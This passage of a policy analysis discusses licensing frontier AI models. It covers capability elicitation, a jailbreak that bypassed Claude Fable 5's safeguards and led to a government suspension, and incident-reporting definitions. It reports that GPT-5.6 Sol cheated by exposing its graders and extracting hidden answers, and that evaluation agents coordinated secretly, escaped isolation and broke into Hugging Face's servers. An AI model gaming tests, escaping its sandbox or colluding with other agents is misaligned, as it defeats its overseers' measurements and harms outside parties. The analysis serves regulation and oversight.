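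The models were small and the researchers had hidden the abilities artificially, so real cases may be harder. But limiting customers to a few fine-tuning examples looks like a poor safeguard if one can be enough.

The experiment also bears on the legal argument over whether a new method "revealed" a capability or created it. Greenblatt and colleagues knew the model already had the ability because they had put it there. With an ordinary model, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has brought out an old skill or taught a new one. A ground for reopening a license should not depend on that distinction, because even the people who did the fine-tuning may be unable to make it.

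### More computation and more attempts

McFadyen and colleagues carried out the broadest of the recent experiments. In the main part, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and the software showed it whether each answer was correct in only half the runs.

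| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

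The gains vary too much between tests for a single correction factor to work for all of them. They also vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering are small partly because testers already use large budgets there.

The cyber results are the most relevant to a license. McFadyen and colleagues reused data from 71 hacking exercises in which ten models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit. The models learned whether they had succeeded, which seems realistic because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25 points with such feedback and 9 without it.

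A model received credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later submitted a wrong one. This scoring is suitable for estimating what a determined attacker could get out of a model, but it overstates how reliable the model would be for an ordinary user. The techniques were deliberately simple, and McFadyen and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher when given large compute budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate their capabilities by more than those of older models. If a statute fixed the test budget at its 2026 level, the test would probably become less informative with each generation of models. They recommend reporting a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score, and a regulator could require the same in a safety submission.

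### The ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games whose rules a player has to work out. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record as it grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

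OpenAI measured this itself and had an interest in a high score. Under a license with a capability limit, it would want a low score and might choose to leave both settings off. ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product, already used both settings, so the official test had measured a weaker system than customers were using. A licensing test should at least use the configuration that the developer sells.

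The next model's scores also differed widely between test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two setups on the same day, both on games that are not public. With the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. With an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations, it scored 98.6 percent at that setting and 99.9 percent, its best score, at a slightly lower one. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter.

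The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent run about $26,000. The better method was also cheaper, so attackers would not need more money to reproduce the higher score.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous should focus mostly on the adapter results, because attackers have no reason to forgo those features. It might still prefer the standard harness for tracking progress across companies.

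### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June to measure its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

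| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

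If a license had set a limit of 40 hours, the same runs could have put the model safely below it or far above it, depending on a scoring rule the license might not have mentioned. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring software work because a model that cheats has not done the work, but it can discard useful evidence when the goal is to measure danger. A model that exploits a flaw in the test environment has shown some skill at finding flaws, which matters for a limit on hacking. It is probably better to report cheating separately and to fix the scoring rule before anyone runs the test.

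### Wording the ground

Under Section 505(e) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, evidence from "tests by new methods" can justify withdrawing a drug's approval. The regulator weighs that evidence together with what it had when it approved the drug.

This wording would avoid most of the dispute over the word "revealed" in the Atomic Energy Act, because a developer could not defend itself by pointing out that the method did not exist when the developer applied for its license.

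Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside evaluator must lose its license if technology makes its methods obsolete. The bill does not automatically reopen the assessments the evaluator made with those methods, though the government could order a fresh assessment of one of the largest developers.

For a frontier AI license, the ground could require all of the following:

- a test, by any method, of the exact weights that the license covers;
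- access to the model that the license permits, or that an attacker could realistically obtain;
- a cost within the means of the attackers considered in the safety submission;
- a score above the limit stated in the license;
- confirmation by the regulator or a laboratory it appoints.

The cost condition excludes findings that only a government could reproduce, unless the submission treated hostile governments as a threat. Developers already accept a similar condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to scale its elicitation to the resources available to the relevant threat actors, but criticizes the company for not specifying them. A license should specify those resources, for example as a dollar amount per attempt and a level of expertise.

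### A limit, a margin and a later score

In a variation on the earlier example, the model's January submission reports a measured score instead of a flat claim that the model could not break into a defended network. The license allows general sale as long as the model breaks into no more than 25 percent of a set of simulated corporate networks.

The developer tests the model on 200 networks, with 10 million tokens for each. The model breaks into 16 of them (8 percent), including 13 (6.5 percent) within the first 5 million tokens.

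McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising at the end of a test by dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, which converts it to a gain per tenfold increase in budget. Here the gain is 1.5 points, so the rate is about 5 points per tenfold increase. If attackers could use 100 million tokens per network, the regulator might expect a score of about 13 percent. That estimate depends on only three networks and on the trend continuing, so the regulator should not rely heavily on it.

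The regulator adds a safety margin of 10 percentage points for methods that nobody has invented yet. The total is 23 percent, which is under the limit, so the regulator grants the license.

In April, outside researchers test the model with new scaffolding on 200 networks, and it breaks into 60, or 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 37 percent, so the true rate could still be just below the limit. The regulator's laboratory repeats the test on 400 new networks, and the model breaks into 124, or 31 percent, with an interval of about 27 to 36 percent. The model has crossed the limit, and the regulator has grounds to reopen the license.

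One could object that the margin was too small. The regulator allowed for a total rise of 15 points, which would have covered the average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but not the 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained from two settings or the 36 points between Astra's two scores at the highest reasoning setting. Points on different benchmarks are not really comparable, but the example shows why it is difficult to set a larger margin. A margin of 36 points would exceed the limit itself, so even a model that never broke into anything would fail.

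A margin can therefore cover ordinary improvements in testing, but the regulator still needs a way to reopen the license after a large improvement. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a margin, which they call a safety buffer, and note that developers could use a smaller one if they monitored how people use the model and responded. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time.

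### Reproducing a finding

Researchers who submit a finding should give the regulator enough detail to rerun the test: the checkpoint, harness, token budget, number of attempts, scoring rules and which safeguards were on. Without these details, even a well-intentioned comparison can be wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

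If the developer updates the model the week after a finding, it can also make the finding impossible to reproduce, even by accident. A license should require the developer to keep every approved checkpoint and give the regulator access on request. If the test no longer elicits the capability in the current version, that may be a reason to lift a restriction, but it does not show that the original finding was wrong.

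A working attack harness is dangerous in itself, so researchers should be able to submit one to the regulator confidentially. If they published it before the regulator had checked it, the capability could spread faster than any suspension could contain it.

### Who may submit a finding

The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report "critical safety incidents", such as stolen weights or a loss of control. A successful laboratory test would not normally qualify. Officials would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's.

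A broader channel would attract weak claims. Competitors would have a motive to submit findings against each other, and some researchers would exaggerate for publicity. Restricting submissions to approved evaluators would reduce the number of weak claims but exclude people like the outside researchers in the example. It seems better to accept findings from anyone who supplies a reproducible test, since a competitor's finding may be correct and the laboratory will discover if it isn't. The regulator could quickly reject incomplete submissions.

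Approved evaluators may also be less free to report than they appear. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood that the review was about confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing law should prevent companies from using such agreements to block reports to the regulator.

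### Whether safeguards count

Suppose the developer's filters and monitoring were off during the April test, and the model breaks into only 3 percent of the networks when they are on. The developer will argue that nothing has changed for the public.

It would be partly right, but its argument for safety has changed. In January it argued that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, and now it has to argue that safeguards will prevent harm from a dangerous model. This requires different evidence, including the results of attempts by skilled people to defeat the filters and proof that thieves could not easily copy the weights. The regulator should reopen the license to examine that evidence, and might then leave the model on sale with the safeguards as license conditions.

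Evaluators need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Testing both versions helps identify whether a problem lies in the model or in its safeguards. A jailbreak can defeat a safeguard without making the underlying model more capable, so the remedy may be a better safeguard. A jailbreak of this kind was at issue when the government halted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

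The FRONTIER Act could allow this approach, since an emergency order may apply only when specified safeguards are missing. Safeguards should count for very little if a model's weights are published. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training.

### When rival models can do the same

A developer facing suspension may show that a competitor's model performs just as well on the same test. The issue is then marginal risk, or how much danger the licensed model adds to what already exists. If attackers could break into 28 percent of the networks with a free alternative, removing a model that scores 31 percent would reduce their success rate by at most about 3 percentage points, while the developer's legitimate customers would lose far more.

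Every developer could use this defense. Two companies could each point to the other's model, so the regulator could never suspend either. The first company to release a dangerous model would in effect raise the limit for all the others. A second model can also add danger even if it is no more capable than the first, because it may be cheaper or less closely monitored.

The FRONTIER Act partly closes off this defense. It excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can rely on a textbook but not on a rival's chatbot. The exclusion applies only to information, not to a model that carries out an attack itself. It is also in some tension with the bill's list of harms, which separately covers help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available". A developer might argue that help from a rival's public model is available in that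 sense.

The regulator should still act on a finding when a model has rivals, but their existence is a good reason to choose a different response. If the rivals are also licensed, the regulator can run the new test on all of them and simultaneously restrict those that cross the limit. If a rival's weights are already public, or its developer is abroad and outside the regulator's reach, suspending one domestic model may achieve little. The regulator might instead require stronger monitoring and give defenders early access. This situation will become more common as the frontier advances over the term of a license.

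### Developers who test hard

The most serious objection to this ground is that it could penalize companies for testing thoroughly. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One spends $5 million on elicitation, finds that its model crosses the limit, and loses its sales. The other runs a cheap test, finds nothing, and keeps selling, so both companies will learn to test less.

Protecting developers that report their own findings would reduce this effect. A developer that promptly reported a discovery could be exempt from fines related to it and have the first chance to propose a restriction. It would still have to accept the restriction, because the danger is the same whoever discovers it. The protection should not cover a developer that hid the result until outsiders were about to report it, since concealment is a separate ground for action.

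Under self-reporting alone, the company that tested less would still have an advantage. The regulator could require all licensees to spend a minimum amount of computation on each test, and could have its own laboratory run any newly reported method on every comparable model. The second company in the example would then face the same test within weeks and gain little from having tested less.

The regulator can also use the safety margin to reward testing. A developer that has tried many methods, and has increased the testing budget until the score stopped rising, is less likely to see a higher score after approval than one that stopped early. The regulator could require a margin of 5 points from the first developer and 15 from the second. With a limit of 25 percent, the first could sell a model that scored 20 percent, while the second would have to stay at or below 10. To keep developers from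 running useless tests to earn the smaller margin, the regulator should give credit only for methods that raised the score on other models.

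## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market three days after their launch, because outside researchers had found a way past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic held no license that could be revoked, and the Commerce Department instead used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, which it lifted 18 days later. The episode is still the closest parallel to revoking a released frontier model's license because of a later finding.

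### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

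The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

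Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Officials seem to have asked for a voluntary withdrawal first. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Neither of Anthropic's June statements mentions such a request.

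At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

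Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed suspended until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access from 1 July.

| Lutnick's letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Reason given |
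|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | License needed for any foreign national | License needed for any foreign national | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| 26 June | No change | No license needed for listed partners or for Anthropic's foreign staff | "Appropriate safeguards" in place |
| 30 June | No license needed | No license needed | Anthropic's commitments |

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who could use the underlying model. The partial return was also a narrower measure than the original order. A regulator with a list of vetted users ready could have started with that measure on 12 June, and the defenders of critical infrastructure would not have lost the model for two weeks.

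### The stated ground

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter of 12 June but described it differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg reported, in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (published by The Straits Times), that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the relevant laws. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick repeated the legal test without giving the facts that met it. This would fit Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details of the national security concern and only verbal evidence of a bypass.

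Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the source of the legal test. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries. The department can send these "is informed" letters privately. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, so customers learned of it from Anthropic.

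The order was much broader than its legal basis. The regulation concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, but the order also applied to people with no connection to them, such as a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. One defense is that a ban limited to China and Russia would have been simple to evade, because an intelligence service could easily open an account in a third country. But it could also have used an American's account, which the order left legal.

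There was also doubt about whether the department had the power to do this. People use Fable 5 remotely, and its weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The department's export bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. The framework fits the weights best, but a control on the weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Another theory treats dangerous answers from the model as the export. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs.

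Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Because Lutnick withdrew the order so soon, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. A licensing statute would avoid most of this dispute, and the parties could instead argue about whether the model was dangerous.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass was a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behavior, and not a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of them. At launch, it had warned that testers would find narrow jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually. No one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

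The company also argued that the results added nothing to what attackers already had. It ran the same tasks on weaker models, and several, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic's position.

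If these tests are right, the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous. The tests are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because the vulnerabilities were so simple that it isn't surprising weaker models could find them too. Officials needed to know whether the same prompting would work on hard targets, where the underlying model is much better than its rivals. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, while Sacks claimed that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Nobody can settle this without the Amazon report and further tests with the same technique.

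Anthropic's account also changed somewhat. On 12 June it described only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until its statement of 30 June. The omission may not matter much if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, but a regulator should be careful about relying on a developer's first public reply.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help and said that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials, and the figure covers only that technique, so variations of it might get past the classifier more often.

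Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic describes the center's view accurately, that view supports the decision to lift the controls but makes the decision to impose them harder to explain.

The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the relaunch that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

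When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user might therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model. If so, the 99 percent figure measures how reliably Fable 5 declines to answer, and the classifier could reduce the danger very little. That would not be a failure of the classifier if Anthropic is right that there was almost no danger to begin with.

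### What the executive order says about licensing

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models.

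The export controls probably don't violate the wording of this clause, though they contradict the impression it gave, and the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. The clause prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but they can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Anthropic also could not have enforced the clause in court, because section 5(c) states that the order creates no rights against the government. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* overstates the text when it describes it as explicitly forbidding an "FDA for AI", an idea some officials had floated in public.

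On 12 June the agencies still had seven weeks to finish the framework, and Lutnick cited no standard for when a model's hacking ability becomes unacceptable.

### A license, a precaution or a punishment

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had in effect created an arbitrary licensing regime. Lutnick did tell Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", and the requirement extended to internal use by foreign staff. When the controls ended, he posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

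On 26 June OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Still, one order to one company and one request to another don't amount to a licensing regime, because a third developer couldn't look up whether it needed permission.

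The argument for suspending the models as a precaution is that the government had a credible report about a model with unusual hacking ability, and could reverse a suspension but not a successful attack. Loveless (2026) points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But officials gave inconsistent reasons. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the finding had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks.

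The suspicion that the June order was a punishment comes from the history between Anthropic and the government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Who attends the talks should not affect whether a model is judged safe, but people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* said the talks went more smoothly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept out of them.

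Other facts count against this reading. Amazon, which supplied the report, is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to want the model banned. The administration also held back OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud. It lifted the controls in less than three weeks, after Anthropic changed the safeguards.

The June case doesn't show which reading is right, because a cautious government and a vindictive one could both have ordered a halt and then negotiated. The best test would be a similar bypass in a rival's released model. A cautious government would halt that model too, whereas a vindictive one probably wouldn't. GPT-5.6 is only a partial test, because officials limited it before release and no one had reported a comparable bypass. It is also impossible to tell whether the halt prevented an attack.

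The case shows that a government can suspend a commercial model that runs on a company's own servers, which some people doubt is practical. After a single letter, the developer withdrew the model from everyone within hours, even though it disagreed and the legal authority was doubtful.

### What would count as enough

The letter of 12 June set no threshold that Anthropic could have checked its model against. The underlying model was already known to be very good at hacking, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 for that reason. The new discovery was a way to bypass the safeguards. Under the Atomic Energy Act's test, the question would be whether a regulator that knew of the bypass would have refused permission. If the government did approve the launch after Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks were likely, one narrow jailbreak is hard to call a reason for refusal, but a universal one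 could be. A license could define both terms and allow suspension only for a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others can obtain it.

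These are sensible criteria, but the draft sets no score at which a government should act. The companies would also write the scale that regulators use to judge them, and a jailbreak's score would fall each time a rival released an equally capable model. The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk instead of using a scale. Amazon's results, as Anthropic describes them, would be unlikely to support such a finding.

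### Whose test, and how much notice

The finding came from a private company, and it is unclear whether a government laboratory reproduced it before Lutnick acted. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, asked for the factual basis of the order and an explanation of the technical evaluation. It also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

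A restriction of a few days would have given a government laboratory time to check the finding. The laboratory could also have run Anthropic's comparison with weaker models itself, and its result would have been more persuasive than Anthropic's.

Ninety minutes is very short notice, though a real emergency can justify giving none. Anthropic may also have had some warning, if Sacks is right that officials asked it to act before issuing the order. The lack of a later hearing, at which someone other than Lutnick would weigh the evidence, was a larger gap in the process. Spencer Fane also found no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal in the letter of 30 June.

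Customers were worse off than Anthropic because they had no part in the talks. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day outage is longer than those for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that let a customer cancel. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for any internal tool that called the models automatically. A regulator could reduce this harm by giving customers time to switch, except where any continued use is dangerous.

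### What would end the suspension

Lutnick imposed the license requirement "until further notice". He explained how to apply for a license but not what an applicant had to prove. Wingrove and Metz reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. The official who spoke to Axios described a different condition, the hardening of the government's own defenses, which Anthropic could not control.

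The letter of 30 June, which Reuters quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

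Some of these terms go well beyond fixing the fault. A bypass in one model led to commitments about models that Anthropic had not yet built. Early access for government testers may be a good idea, but a regulator that can obtain such terms in exchange for lifting a suspension has a reason to suspend more often than safety requires. A statute could limit the conditions for lifting a suspension to fixing the problem that caused it, and impose broader duties through rules that apply to every developer.

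The commitments are also hard to enforce fairly. A regulator can check whether a company reported an attack more easily than whether it worked "diligently" on protocols. This difficulty matters because, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Lutnick did not define those circumstances, so if researchers found another narrow bypass, Anthropic could not tell from the letter whether Fable 5 could stay on sale.

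## Serious incidents: definitions tested against the cases of 2026

The government halted Fable 5 over a weakness that researchers had found, without waiting for an attack. A month later, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A licensing law would need to define "serious incident" in a way that settles whether such an event reopens a license. Five existing laws and bills define something similar, but their definitions differ on whether the break-in counts.

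### Five definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four types of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

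The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same list and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists the same four types but does not require injury for the first and third. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the theft to the federal government but not to either state.

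The EU's AI Act has a different list. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the reporting deadlines for developers that sign it.

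The AI Kill Switch Act defines four types of "covered incident". One is unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An asterisk in the table marks an interpretation where the wording is open to argument.

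| Text | Harm required | Near misses | Internal use and testing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury, except for dangerous deception | Only dangerous deception | Internal use counts. Tests designed to elicit deception do not count as deception incidents | 15 days from discovery |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
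| FRONTIER Act | None for weight theft, loss of control or dangerous deception | Yes, once control or weights are lost | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths or $100 million for unintended conduct; none for the other types | Yes, for the other types | Structured testing does not count; internal use is unclear* | 15 days from awareness |
| EU AI Act and code | One of the listed harms, with no figures | No* | Testing before a model reaches the market is exempt, except in real-world conditions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

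California, New York and the FRONTIER Act also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers have five days under the code to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights.

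Even the widest of these definitions probably does not cover blocked attempts. If a model tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the developer has not lost control, and the FRONTIER Act requires a report only if the attempt also involved dangerous deception. Reports of blocked attempts could warn a regulator before any harm occurs.

The California, New York and FRONTIER texts also do not define "loss of control". New York could add a definition more easily than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act, while California's agency has no comparable power.

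When a reporting deadline starts to run may matter as much as its length. In California, it starts when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and under the FRONTIER Act, it can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by putting off the conclusion. A company that fails to look for incidents faces no penalty under any of these three deadlines. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders clear ways to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

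### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that, in its words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", Broadband Breakfast reported. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable, unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The agents escaped their isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems, the live servers its customers use.

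The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

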